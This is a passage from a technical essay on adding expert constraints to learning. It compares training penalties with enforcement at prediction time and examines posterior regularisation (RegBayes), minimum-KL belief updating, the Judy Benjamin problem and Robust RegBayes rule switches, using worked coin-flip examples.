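Learning or raising the weight makes a model follow the rule more closely, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, analysed this for classifiers with a rule that lists the permitted labels for each input. Their penalty is C times V, where V is the average probability that the classifier gives to forbidden labels. Calculating V doesn't require the true labels, so unlabelled examples can contribute.

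The benefit is a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and on new data. Wang and colleagues' measure of error is never above 1, so the best model under the penalised objective has V at most 1/C above the lowest achievable value. Training therefore searches a smaller set of models, which has less capacity to fit chance patterns in the training data. How much this helps depends on how many models the rule excludes. In their logistic regression example, a rule that removes one of ten labels lowers their bound on the set's capacity by less than 3%.

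The penalty can bias training towards a less accurate model, even if the rule is always correct. If f is the most accurate model available, the penalty can raise the error by up to C times the difference between V(f) and the lowest achievable V. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and V = 0.10, and another has an error of 0.25 and V = 0. Any C above 0.5 selects the less accurate one, because the penalty gives extra weight to one kind of mistake. There is no bias if the most accurate model also has the lowest violation, and an expressive network with a reliable rule may come close to that.

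The alternative is to train normally and subtract a fixed amount μ from the score of every forbidden label at prediction time. Wang and colleagues prove that some positive μ lowers the cross-entropy loss exactly when the model violates the rule more than the true labels do. If the true labels break the rule 5% of the time and the model gives forbidden labels a probability of 20%, a moderate μ lowers the loss. Banning those labels outright would give the true label zero probability in 5% of cases, which makes the loss infinite.

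A training penalty and strict enforcement treat violations in opposite ways. Suppose the rule is always right and a classifier gives 0.3 to the true label, 0.1 to another permitted label and 0.6 to forbidden ones. A training penalty increases the loss because of the 0.6. Strict enforcement discards the 0.6 and rescales the rest, so the true label gets 0.75. If strict enforcement is applied during training, the objective becomes the ordinary loss minus a violation term, so training gives the model no incentive to avoid forbidden labels.

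Enforcement during training can make up for the bias from a penalty. But if the rule is unreliable, a heavy training penalty can leave nothing for later enforcement to improve. If the rule is wrong for 5% of inputs and some available model never violates it, this happens whenever C is at least 20. These theorems cover single labels, not sequences. They still fit Chang and colleagues' citation results, where a model that kept breaking the rules gained more from enforcement at decoding than from constraints in training.

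Enforcing a constraint at prediction time also makes it hold on new inputs, which a training penalty can't guarantee. Signorelli and Lombardi (2025), in *Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation*, trained networks whose outputs had to stay inside a fixed region. On synthetic test data from a wider range than the training data, 34.1% of outputs were valid without constraints and 91.2% with Lagrangian training. On hourly time series from a forecasting competition, the figures were 89.4% and 98.0%. Moving each invalid output to the nearest valid point gave 100% on both, as did an output layer that can represent only valid points. Both methods guarantee valid outputs only if the modeller can describe the region exactly, and the output layer also needs the region to have a suitable shape.

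### What penalties do well

A penalty can encode any constraint whose violation has a usable gradient, whatever the architecture. The modeller doesn't need a tractable posterior, a projection or a sum over labellings, and standard optimisers handle the penalty in the same backward pass as the loss. Many classical constrained solvers can't be used on networks with billions of parameters because they need a convex problem or heavy computation at every step.

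Training with fixed weights is only slightly faster than training with learned ones. In two timing tests by Ramirez and colleagues, Lagrangian training took 5.2% and 1.6% longer per run, much less time than one extra run to tune a weight. The stronger argument for a fixed weight is simplicity. Lagrangian methods may need damping, which adds settings to tune. Their multipliers also fluctuate when each step uses only a small batch of data, because the measured violation is noisy.

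Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a meaningful threshold. If an expert says only that shorter sentences are generally better, the modeller would have to invent a bound to use a constrained method.

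## Is posterior regularisation more than a penalty on a distribution?

Written out in full, posterior regularisation looks a lot like another penalty method. Once Zhu and colleagues eliminate the slack, the RegBayes problem is to minimise

KL(q‖p(M|D)) + g(E_q[ψ])

with no constraints except that q must be a probability distribution. The first term keeps the answer close to the prior and the data, and the second adds a cost for breaking the expert's rule. Penalty-based training minimises loss(M) + C v(M), which has the same two parts. The visible difference is that the unknown is now a distribution q instead of a single model M.

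### The case that it is only a penalty

As Ganchev and colleagues point out, every cap on the slack has a penalty weight that gives the same distribution. In the coin example, the expert wants a mean of at most 0.5. Capping the excess at 0.102 gives the same distribution as penalising it with weight C = 2, with a mean of about 0.60. A cap of 0.025 corresponds to C = 4, and a cap of zero corresponds to any C above 4.62, the constraint's multiplier. A hinge penalty on the mean is therefore exact in the same way as a linear penalty on a single parameter.

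Sometimes q drops out of the problem altogether. Ganchev and colleagues consider two classifiers that see different views of the same example, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links to it. The constraint is that both must give each label the same probability. If the classifiers start with probabilities p₁(y) and p₂(y), the closest distribution on which they agree is proportional to √(p₁(y)p₂(y)), and the divergence is

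−2 log Σ √(p₁(y)p₂(y))

This is twice the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If one classifier gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, the compromise distribution q gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and the penalty is about 0.22. A programmer could put this formula into a training loss without computing q.

For constraints on hidden labels, the sceptic is largely right. Training still finds a single setting of the parameters, and the minimum divergence is a penalty on that setting, normally with a weight of 1. Ganchev and colleagues say that a similar algorithm works for any weight from 0 to 1, but not for larger ones. The differences are more substantial in RegBayes, where q is a distribution over the models themselves.

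### Shrinking the distribution to a point

To get from RegBayes to penalty-based training, require q to put all its probability on one model. The average of ψ is then just ψ(M). With a finite set of models, the KL divergence is −log p(M|D), so up to a constant the objective becomes

−log p(D|M) − log π(M) + g(ψ(M))

This is MAP estimation with a penalty. If the parameter is continuous, a point mass has infinite divergence from the posterior, but the argument still holds for a very narrow distribution of fixed width, because its narrowness adds the same large constant to the objective wherever it is centred.

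The coin example shows the effect of this restriction. After three heads in four flips, the loss is about 0.893 for a heads-probability of 0.8 and 1.386 for 0.5. A penalty of C per unit above 0.5 adds 0.3C to the objective for 0.8, so the point estimate stays at 0.8 until C reaches about 1.65, then jumps to 0.5. With a full distribution and a hinge penalty on the mean, the mean falls gradually from 0.668 to 0.5 as C rises from 0 to 4.62. At C = 2, the point estimate satisfies the expert's rule but the distribution doesn't, so a weight that suits one method can't just be reused for the other.

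The penalised estimate jumps partly because the heads-probability has only three possible values. When the heads-probability could be any number between 0 and 1, the estimate moved smoothly. But a point estimate can also jump on a continuous problem if the loss is not convex, as in the cosine example, where it went from one end of the range to the other.

### What the distribution adds

The penalised estimate of 0.5 and the tilted posterior, with probabilities of 0.225, 0.550 and 0.225, both give the next flip an even chance of landing heads, but they give different probabilities for longer runs. The probability of five heads in a row is 3.1% under the point estimate and 9.1% under the tilted posterior, because the coin might still have a heads-probability of 0.8. Anyone betting on runs needs the tilted posterior's figure, provided that the expert's statement was about the mean.

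Chamon and colleagues point out that the exact problem over a distribution q is also convex, however irregular ψ is as a function of M, because an average is linear in q. Zhu and colleagues rely on this linearity in their classifiers. They chose to score each example with the average over q instead of the mode, partly because the average keeps the computation easy.

This convexity is of limited help in practice. It holds when distributions are mixed, but a Langevin sampler moves individual samples. Chamon and colleagues note that convexity under that kind of movement needs further conditions, including convex inequality features. A sampler can therefore get stuck between separate regions of high probability even though the problem has only one solution. The mean-field approximation also loses the convexity.

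Stating a bound instead of a weight also helps when more data arrives. In the coin example, suppose the modeller uses C = 5, which is enough to enforce the expert's bound after three heads in four flips. Four more flips bring the total to six heads in eight. The proportion of heads is the same, but the evidence is stronger, so the same weight now leaves the mean at about 0.60. Enforcing the bound now takes a multiplier of 9.24, twice what it took after four flips. A modeller who states the bound gets the new multiplier by solving the dual, while one who states a weight has to notice that it no longer works.

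But this advantage doesn't depend on having a distribution. Lagrangian training also finds a multiplier from a stated bound, but returns a single model. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues set C by hand in their classifiers. The choice between a bound and a weight is separate from the choice between a distribution and a point, although papers comparing the methods can easily conflate the two.

### Meeting a bound on average

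A constraint on an average can have strange solutions. In the earlier example with three models, M1 (loss 0) always broke the expert's rule, M2 (loss 0.6) broke it half the time, which was the highest acceptable rate, and M3 (loss 1) never broke it. M2 was the best single choice, but no weight on the share of violations could select it.

A distribution can do better than M2 by this measure. Putting half the probability on M1 and half on M3 meets the bound exactly, with an expected loss of 0.5, even though one of those two models always breaks the rule. If the modeller draws a new model for each output, the distribution breaks the rule half the time, just as M2 would. But if the modeller draws one model and deploys it permanently, there is an even chance that the system will always break the rule.

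The KL divergence softens this result only while data are scarce. If the three models have equal prior probability and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the regularised posterior is about 0.344 for M1, 0.311 for M2 and 0.344 for M3. Its multiplier is 1, the same weight at which M1 and M3 tie in penalty-based training. With ten times as much data of the same kind, M2's probability falls to 0.155, and with still more data it approaches zero, leaving the probability split evenly between the two extremes, M1 and M3.

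If the expert means that no model in use should break the rule more than half the time, the modeller needs a different feature with a bound of zero. The feature equals 1 for models over the limit and 0 for the others. This constraint removes M1 and leaves M2 and M3 with probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. Ten times the data would raise M2's probability to 0.98.

### Penalising the average or averaging the penalty

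The same issue arises with soft constraints. A modeller who wants to charge for exceeding b can write the cost in two ways:

- a penalty on the average, C max(0, E_q[ψ] − b)
- an average penalty, C E_q[max(0, ψ(M) − b)]

A penalty on the average lets models below the bound offset models above it. An average penalty prevents this by penalising each model's excess separately. Zhu and colleagues also replaced a penalty on the average with an average penalty when they turned MedLDA into Gibbs MedLDA, and there too the average penalty is always at least as large. For the tilted coin posterior, the penalty on the average is zero because the mean is exactly 0.5. The average penalty is 0.068C because 22.5% of the probability is on a value that exceeds the bound by 0.3.

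As in Gibbs MedLDA, an average penalty leaves no multiplier to find. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves the general rule: if the normalising constant is finite, the distribution that minimises an average loss plus the KL divergence from the prior is the prior multiplied by exp(−loss) and rescaled. Here the loss for each model is −log p(D|M) + C v(M), where v(M) is the excess, so the solution is

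q(M) ∝ π(M) p(D|M) exp(−C v(M))

The penalty has become an ordinary factor that multiplies the prior and the likelihood.

This formula also gives the closest link between the two methods. The most probable model under this q minimises −log p(D|M) − log π(M) + C v(M), and penalty-based training with the same prior and C gives the same model. A penalised point estimate is therefore the MAP estimate of a posterior with an average penalty. For the coin at C = 2, the average penalty leaves 0.5 slightly more probable than 0.8, so the mode is 0.5, consistent with the jump at 1.65.

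| Method | q(0.2) | q(0.5) | q(0.8) | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary posterior | 0.037 | 0.365 | 0.598 | 0.668 |
| Penalised point estimate, C above 1.65 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Penalty on the average, C = 2 | 0.089 | 0.479 | 0.431 | 0.602 |
| Penalty on the average, C above 4.62 | 0.225 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| Average penalty, C = 2 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.449 | 0.619 |
| Average penalty, C = 9.24 | 0.085 | 0.830 | 0.085 | 0.500 |
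| Prior truncated to values up to 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.907 | 0 | 0.472 |

Three of the methods reach a mean of 0.5, but their distributions are very different. The penalty on the average reaches it partly by raising the probability of 0.2, which the flips had made unlikely. The average penalty treats 0.2 and 0.5 alike, because neither exceeds the bound, so it keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the ordinary posterior and moves most of the probability to 0.5. Its result is further from the ordinary posterior, with a divergence of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the penalty on the average. The smaller divergence doesn't make the penalty on the average the better method, because the two results fit different statements by the expert.

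As C grows, the average penalty approaches truncation. Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* that, for continuous distributions, the truncated distribution is the closest one that stays inside the permitted region. They also prove that no finite multiplier or penalty weight can produce it. For a point estimate, by contrast, any C above 1.65 rules out 0.8 completely.

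This hardly matters for the coin, because an average penalty with C = 30 gives 0.8 a probability of about 0.02%. It matters more in physical simulation, the application Blanke and colleagues have in mind, because a model's output often becomes its next input and small violations of a conservation law can build up. Their sampler pairs each sample with a copy that always stays in the permitted region, and pulls the two together. The multiplier now applies to the average difference between sample and copy, and a finite value is enough.

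The order of averaging also affects the result when there is a lot of data. Suppose the data come equally from two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2, but every model in the set has only one centre. The ordinary posterior settles on a single centre near 0, which predicts badly. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) introduces *predictively oriented* posteriors, which are chosen for the quality of their averaged prediction and can keep half their probability near each true centre. Averaging the models' individual scores instead leads back to a single centre. The same happens with M1, M2 and M3, where constraining the average ends in a split, while limiting each model ends at M2.

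Scoring the averaged prediction makes the solution harder to compute. According to *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), the solution satisfies only a fixed-point equation with q on both sides, so nobody can evaluate its density directly or use standard samplers. RegBayes has a milder form of this problem. Its multipliers depend on q, but once the modeller has found them, the rest of the formula is explicit.

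### Can one penalty reproduce a posterior mean?

A defender of penalties might reply that a cleverly designed penalty could return the posterior mean instead of the mode, and so get some of the benefit of averaging without a distribution. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, examines this for a quantity x measured with normal noise of variance t. Given a measurement y, the penalised estimate minimises

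R(x) + (x − y)²/(2t)

If R is the negative log of the prior density, this gives the MAP estimate at every noise level. Gribonval had already shown that at any one noise level, some other R gives the posterior mean.

Liu proves that if the prior is confined to a bounded region and isn't a single point, no single R gives the posterior mean at two different noise levels, even if R is non-convex or has kinks. In the proof, each noise level fixes its penalty, up to an added constant, over the interior of the range of possible means. The penalty for the lower noise level minus the penalty for the higher one is positive there, but shrinks to zero towards the most distant point of the region. This difference is therefore not constant, so the two levels need different penalties. Normal priors are not bounded, and for them a single quadratic penalty works at every noise level.

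Collecting more data changes the noise level too. If each reading has variance 6, the average of two readings has variance 3 and the average of three has variance 2. A penalty designed to reproduce the posterior mean after two readings would be wrong after the third, even though the prior hasn't changed.

The error added by using a penalty can be small, though. In Liu's simplest example, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The penalty designed for a variance of 2 adds 0.0026 to the mean squared error at a variance of 3, where the posterior mean has an error of about 0.74. The penalty designed for 3 adds 0.0020 at 2, and a compromise penalty adds about 0.0006 at each variance. Liu's lower bound on the added error for any shared penalty is about 0.00000001, so a better compromise may exist. The theorem rules out an exact equivalence between penalties and posterior means, but in this example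 a modeller who only needs the mean would increase the error by less than half a percent by using a penalty.

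## Is the regularised posterior still Bayesian?

A Bayesian fixes a prior and a likelihood before the data arrive, and every later belief follows from those choices. The regularised posterior is the ordinary posterior multiplied by an extra factor, exp(−λψ(M)). Whether it is still Bayesian depends on whether that factor could have been part of the prior or the likelihood from the start.

### When the constraint amounts to a new prior

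Zhu and colleagues address this question in two remarks after their representation theorem. If neither the feature nor the multiplier depends on the data, the factor defines a new prior, π′(M) ∝ π(M) exp(−λψ(M)), and applying Bayes' rule to that prior gives the regularised posterior. Truncated priors are an example, because their multiplier is infinite whatever the data.

In the coin example, the feature doesn't depend on the flips, but the multiplier λ does. After three heads in four flips, the prior that would have led to the regularised posterior assigns probabilities of about 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048 to the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After six heads in eight, the matching prior assigns them about 0.938, 0.059 and 0.004. After two heads in four, the constraint is inactive and the matching prior is uniform. Because the matching prior changes with the flips, nobody could have written it down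 before flipping the coin.

The second remark covers cases where the extra factor depends on the data. If the product of the prior, the likelihood and this factor has a finite sum over all models and all possible data sets, it defines a joint distribution with its own prior and likelihood. Applying Bayes' rule to that joint distribution gives the regularised posterior. Zhu and colleagues call this implicit Bayesian conditionalisation. If the sum is infinite, they write, no implicit prior and likelihood exist.

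I think that last step needs qualifying.

For a data set of fixed size, a modeller can pick any distribution m(D) over the possible data sets and define the joint distribution as m(D) times the regularised posterior for D. This joint distribution sums to one, and conditioning it on D gives back the regularised posterior. Some prior and likelihood therefore always produce the regularised posterior, though they may have little to do with any model the modeller believes. A harder test is whether the posteriors are consistent with one another as data accumulate, and the regularised posteriors in the coin example fail this test.

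### The coin over time

The uniform prior already has a mean of 0.5, so imposing the expert's rule before the first flip changes nothing. Three heads in four flips then raise the mean to 0.668. If the modeller imposes the rule after the flips, the mean is 0.5. The result depends on the order, whereas under Bayes' rule the order of two pieces of evidence makes no difference.

Suppose the modeller uses the constrained posterior (0.225, 0.550 and 0.225) as the prior for the next flip, which lands heads. Bayes' rule gives 0.090, 0.550 and 0.360, with a mean of about 0.58, so this single flip breaks the constraint. Imposing it again takes a further multiplier of 2.31 and gives 0.198, 0.604 and 0.198. Constraining the posterior from all five flips once gives the same result, because successive tilts multiply together.

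Using the constrained posterior as the prior for the next update goes wrong when later flips reverse the earlier trend. Suppose two tails follow the first four flips, making three heads and three tails. The ordinary posterior now has a mean of 0.5 and needs no constraint, but updating the constrained posterior gives a mean of 0.36 because the old tilt against heads is still in place. It is safer to update the ordinary posterior and apply the constraint afresh each time.

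Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, describes a similar problem with approximate posteriors. If a modeller restricts the posterior to a simple family, such as Gaussians, and uses each approximation as the next prior, the result generally differs from the best approximation to the posterior given all the data. Recovering that best approximation requires a correction term for each past example. In the coin example, the correction removes the old tilt.

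Even the safer procedure isn't Bayesian. Before any flips the mean is 0.5. If the first flip lands heads, the rule holds the mean at 0.5, and if it lands tails, the mean falls to 0.38. So the modeller expects the mean to fall before seeing the flip. A Bayesian can't expect this, because the average of the possible posterior means, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the current mean. No likelihood that gives tails a positive probability can produce these beliefs from the uniform prior.

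### Does it still find the truth?

A posterior is consistent if its probability concentrates on the true model as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues warn that the flexibility of RegBayes might lead to inconsistent posteriors, and leave a systematic analysis to future work.

The regularised posterior concentrates on the true model if there are finitely many models, the ordinary posterior is consistent, and the true model satisfies the constraint. Putting all the probability on the true model is then permitted, and the KL divergence of that distribution from the ordinary posterior is minus the log of the true model's posterior probability, which goes to zero as data accumulate. The regularised posterior is the permitted distribution closest to the ordinary posterior, so its divergence also goes to zero and it concentrates on the true model too. With continuous parameters, the same reasoning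 works if every model near the truth satisfies the constraint. The argument doesn't establish consistency for the infinite latent SVM, where each new example adds a margin constraint that the true model may not satisfy.

If the expert is wrong, more data can make the error worse. Suppose the coin's heads-probability is really 0.8. Whenever more than half of n flips land heads, the constrained posterior gives 0.5 a probability of

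1 / (1 + 2 × 0.8ⁿ)

This is 0.55 after four flips, 0.82 after ten and practically 1 after a hundred. The number of heads doesn't appear in the formula, so 51 heads in 100 flips lead to the same beliefs as 100 heads. Only the multiplier differs, at 4.6 for 51 heads and 231 for 100, which is a good reason to report it alongside the posterior.

### Minimum-KL updating and Jeffrey's rule

Philosophers have argued since about 1980 over whether moving to the closest distribution that satisfies a constraint is a rational way to update beliefs. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) sets out the case P. M. Williams made for it in 1980. If the constraint is that some event is certain, minimising the KL divergence gives the same result as ordinary conditioning, so the method generalises Bayes' rule. It also seems suitably cautious, because it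 changes beliefs no more than the constraint requires.

The method also generalises Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for evidence that falls short of certainty, such as a glimpse of something by candlelight. If the glimpse changes the probability of an event E, the rule leaves all the probabilities conditional on E, and on its opposite, as they were:

q(A) = q(E) p(A|E) + q(not E) p(A|not E)

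Suppose after the four flips, the expert says there is a 20% chance that the coin's heads-probability is 0.8. Jeffrey's rule sets q(0.8) to 0.2 and divides the other 80% between 0.2 and 0.5 in their existing proportions, giving q(0.2) = 0.074 and q(0.5) = 0.726. Exponential tilting gives the same result. The feature is 1 for the value 0.8 and 0 for the others, so the tilt leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged.

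### The Judy Benjamin problem

Van Fraassen's objection uses a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games, in an area divided equally into Blue (friendly) and Red (enemy) territory. Each half contains a headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she gives each of the four quarters a probability of 1/4. Her own headquarters then radios that it doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability that she is in the Red headquarters area is 3/4.

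Minimising the KL divergence raises the probability that she is in Blue territory from 0.5 to 0.533, even though the message seems to carry no information about whether she is in Red or Blue territory. The remaining probability is 0.351 for the Red headquarters area and 0.117 for the Red second company area.

The increase comes from the way the divergence splits into parts:

KL(q‖p) = (cost of changing the Red–Blue split) + q(Red) × (cost of changing beliefs within Red)

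Moving from even odds to 3:1 within Red adds about 0.131 times q(Red) to the KL divergence, so giving Red less probability makes this term smaller. The same thing happens for any odds other than even, so Judy grows more confident that she is in Blue territory almost regardless of what headquarters tells her. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, which dates from 1997, ask what she should do if she knows that such a message is coming but not which odds it will give. She could predict the direction in which she will change her mind, as the modeller could with the coin.

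Van Fraassen added a good reply from Williams in a note before publication. As the stated probability approaches 1, the message approaches "you are not in the Red second company area". Conditioning on that gives Blue a probability of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and the minimum-KL answer approaches the same figure. A rule that always left Blue at 0.5 would have to jump from 0.5 to 2/3 at the limit. Van Fraassen conceded that this might begin to provide the justification the method had lacked.

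### Conditioning on the report itself

Grove and Halpern avoid the jump by treating the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, not as an order to Judy about what to believe. She starts with a uniform distribution over the ways headquarters might divide probability among the four quarters, conditions on the message, and then averages the beliefs headquarters might hold. Under that distribution, the probability headquarters gives to Blue is independent of how it divides Red's probability, so Blue stays at 0.5 for every message. Hearing a stated probability, even one very close to 1, is a different event from learning that she is outside one area.

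This matches most people's intuition, but it depends on several assumptions. Judy must trust headquarters completely, and headquarters must have been certain to send a message of this form whatever it believed. "Uniform" also has no unique meaning here, as Grove and Halpern acknowledge, because a distribution that is uniform over the four probabilities isn't uniform over, say, their squares.

The same approach works for the coin. Suppose the expert would say "no more likely heads than tails" for 90% of coins with a heads-probability of 0.2 or 0.5, and for 10% of coins with 0.8. Treating the statement as data gives these three values posterior probabilities of 0.080, 0.779 and 0.142, with a mean heads-probability of 0.519. The modeller has weighed the expert's opinion against the flips without enforcing it, and the order of the evidence no longer matters. But the modeller must estimate how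 often the expert would say this about each kind of coin.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, work out when a modeller can ignore how a report was generated and still get the right answer. Ordinary conditioning works when the chance of receiving the report is the same in every situation compatible with it. The Monty Hall puzzle typically breaks this condition. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. The host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but had a choice if it was behind door 1, so the two remaining doors are not equally likely. Jeffrey's rule needs a similar condition within each of the groups whose probabilities the report specifies.

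The results for minimum-KL updating are much less favourable. Suppose a forecaster might send either of two reports, each giving one probability for rain and another for wind, where both, one or neither may occur. Grünwald and Halpern prove that minimum-KL updating can't match full conditioning for both reports unless the update on each report reduces to Jeffrey's rule. This happens when imposing one of the report's probabilities also makes the other correct. They also cite Seidenfeld's earlier proof that, under very weak conditions, no fuller account of the situation reproduces the minimum-KL answer for messages like the one in the Judy Benjamin problem.

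Minimum-KL updating is nearly the same as conditioning in one important case, when the constraint is an observed average over many independent outcomes. For example, if someone reports that a fair die averaged 4.5 over thousands of rolls, the tilted distribution gives a six a probability of about 0.35, and close to 35% of those rolls will have been sixes. The linguist's estimate that a quarter of sentences have no verb would come close to this case if it were a count from the same large text. The expert's opinion about one coin doesn't fit, because there is no large set of coins to average over.

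### Would another divergence do better?

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, keep the idea of changing the distribution as little as possible but question how to measure the change. They show that all f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence, agree with Jeffrey's rule where it applies. The differences appear in Judy's case, where the formulas give the following results.

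| Divergence minimised | Probability of Blue territory |
| --- | --- |
| Inverse KL, KL(p‖q) | 0.500 |
| Hellinger | 0.517 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.533 |
| Chi-squared | 0.556 |

The inverse KL divergence weights the penalty for changing beliefs within Red by the old probability of Red. That probability is fixed, so Judy can't reduce the penalty by becoming less confident that she is in Red. Eva and colleagues favour this version, arguing that it serves the aim of holding accurate beliefs.

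The choice of divergence also matters for expert constraints. For the coin, minimising the inverse divergence gives probabilities of 0.318, 0.365 and 0.318, whereas RegBayes gives 0.225, 0.550 and 0.225. The inverse divergence leaves the probability of the value 0.5 at 0.365, as it was after the flips, and splits the rest equally between the other two values. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, and the expert's statement gives no reason to prefer either.

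Philosophers haven't settled the matter. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) argues that a form of Jeffrey's rule solves the puzzle, while *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) defends the minimum-KL answer as the intuitive one. *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2022) holds that the rational response is a family of distributions. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019) discusses Anubav Vasudevan's reading, in which minimum-KL updating amounts to assuming that the informant has left out nothing relevant. This reading is useful to a modeller, who can ask the expert whether that assumption is true.

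### Generalised Bayesian updating

Some statisticians have dropped the requirement that every update come from a likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) start from a loss instead. As Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, summarise the result, requirements of coherence force the update into the form

q(M) ∝ π(M) exp(−w × loss)

where w is a learning rate that sets how much the data count. Losses from separate batches add up, so with a fixed w it doesn't matter whether the modeller processes them together or one after another.

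An average penalty with a fixed weight C fits this scheme, and because its factor doesn't depend on the data, it also amounts to a new prior. A bound on the average of ψ doesn't fit, because its multiplier changes with every flip. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022) define a posterior more broadly, as the solution to an optimisation problem specified by a loss, a divergence from the prior and a set of permitted distributions. A hard expert constraint narrows that set. But this definition is so broad that we can infer little about how the beliefs will behave over time from the fact that a posterior satisfies it.

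The learning rate w and C share a problem. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif study a version of Bayes' rule for possibility functions, which score each parameter value from 0 to 1 and give the best-supported value a score of 1. There, the quantity that plays the role of p(D) never falls when w is reduced, so choosing w to maximise it picks the smallest value allowed. They conclude that "one cannot learn how well one knows something" from this evidence alone.

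Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif also examine Zellner's argument that Bayes' rule is the only rule that loses no information. Zellner measures this loss by the KL divergence from the ordinary posterior. By that measure, the coin's constrained posterior loses 0.41 even if the expert is right and the constraint adds information the flips didn't provide. They point out that such conclusions depend on the chosen measure, so Zellner's result is a weak objection to using expert constraints.

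### What a credible interval promises

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of a posterior's probability. With an ordinary posterior, such intervals are also guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time on average, if the true parameter is a draw from the prior and the data come from the likelihood.

A 95% credible set from a regularised posterior q contains 95% of q's probability, but it may not contain the true value 95% of the time, as an ordinary Bayesian set does on average when the true value is drawn from the prior. Suppose someone draws coins at random from the uniform prior, flips each one 20 times and applies the expert's rule. Whenever more than half the flips land heads, 0.5 has a probability of 97.7% under q, so the smallest 95% credible set contains only that value. A coin with a heads-probability of 0.8 produces more than ten heads over 99% of the time.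 For a third of the coins, the set almost always misses the true value. If the constraint amounts to a fixed new prior, the 95% guarantee holds for coins drawn from that new prior.

The width of an interval can also fail to show how much the data have revealed. In the infinite latent SVM, each classifier weight keeps its prior variance of 1, so its 95% interval is about 3.9 units wide whether it is computed after ten examples or ten thousand. A modeller who needs intervals with a known error rate can test them by simulation, drawing parameters from a realistic range, generating data, applying the expert's constraint and counting how often the intervals contain the true values.

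## Can it use expert rules that may be wrong?

When the expert was wrong about the coin, more flips made the error worse, because the method enforced the bound however many heads came up. *Robust RegBayes* (Mei, Zhu and Zhu, 2014) tries to prevent this by letting the method drop a rule. Several people say how strongly they believe each rule, and a switch in the model can turn a rule off if their answers disagree or the data don't support it.

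### From a logical rule to an expectation constraint

Mei and colleagues write their rules in first-order logic, which allows statements about every object of some kind. They apply these rules to topic models, where each word in a document has a hidden topic. A seed rule could be that every occurrence of "monkey" belongs to topic 3. A must-link rule could be that "monkey" and "gorilla" always share a topic, and a cannot-link rule that "monkey" and "apple" never do. A zoologist can write such rules without supplying a prior over thousands of word probabilities.

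The constraint feature ψ is the fraction of cases in which the rule holds. In their slides, Mei and colleagues count only occurrences of "monkey" as cases for the seed rule "if the word is 'monkey', its topic is 3". The rule is trivially true of every other word, so counting all words would make almost any seed rule look satisfied. If "monkey" occurs 50 times and 40 of those occurrences have topic 3, ψ is 0.8. For a cannot-link rule, the cases are pairs, so 50 occurrences of "monkey" and 30 of "apple" give 1,500 cases. When there are too many pairs to check, the algorithm samples some at random.

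In the basic version, the expert supplies a target b for this fraction, and the constraint is

|E_q[ψ] − b| ≤ ε + ξ

where ε is a small tolerance and each unit of the slack ξ costs C. The solution is again a tilted posterior, but with the factor exp(λψ), so that a positive λ favours the rule. The dual problem finds λ, which spares the expert a difficult choice, since few people could say whether a rule about monkeys deserves a weight of 5 or 500.

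### The on/off switch

The robust version treats b as unknown. Each of n people states a belief between 0 and 1, and the model treats these numbers as noisy readings of b. Each rule also has a variable s, which is 1 if the rule is reliable and 0 if it isn't, with equal prior probability. The model assumes that the beliefs cluster around b in a narrow bell curve (the spike) if the rule is reliable, and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (the slab) if it isn't. The method estimates the width of the spike from the data.

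A rough calculation shows how much agreement this takes. Suppose the width of the spike equals the standard deviation of the stated beliefs, and ignore the cut-offs at 0 and 1. The spike then fits better than the slab if the standard deviation is below about 0.24. With 20 people, the beliefs favour "reliable" by nearly 50 million to one if the standard deviation is 0.1, and "unreliable" by about 74 to one if it is 0.3.

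The constraint now applies to the average of s(ψ − b), so it has no force when s is 0. With y for the hidden topics, the solution for one rule is

q(y, b, s) ∝ p(y, b, s | D, beliefs) exp(λs(ψ − b))

The target can also shift slightly. If the rule is on, the estimate of b is the average belief minus λσ²/n, where σ is the width of the spike and n is the number of people. With 20 people, σ = 0.1 and λ = 100, the target drops by 0.05.

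The formula also shows how the data can count against a rule. Let K be the smallest KL divergence at which the topics and the target can agree. If the constraint holds exactly, summing over y and b gives

odds that the rule is on = odds from the beliefs × exp(−K)

A rule with a divergence K of only 0.41, like the coin expert's, would keep about two thirds of its odds. But K can be enormous in a large collection of documents. Suppose a rule requires 100 words to go from a 10% to a 90% probability of having some topic, each independently of the others. K is then about 176, which is far more than enough to cancel the odds of 50 million to one from the 20 people who agreed. About 200 such people would have to agree to offset it.

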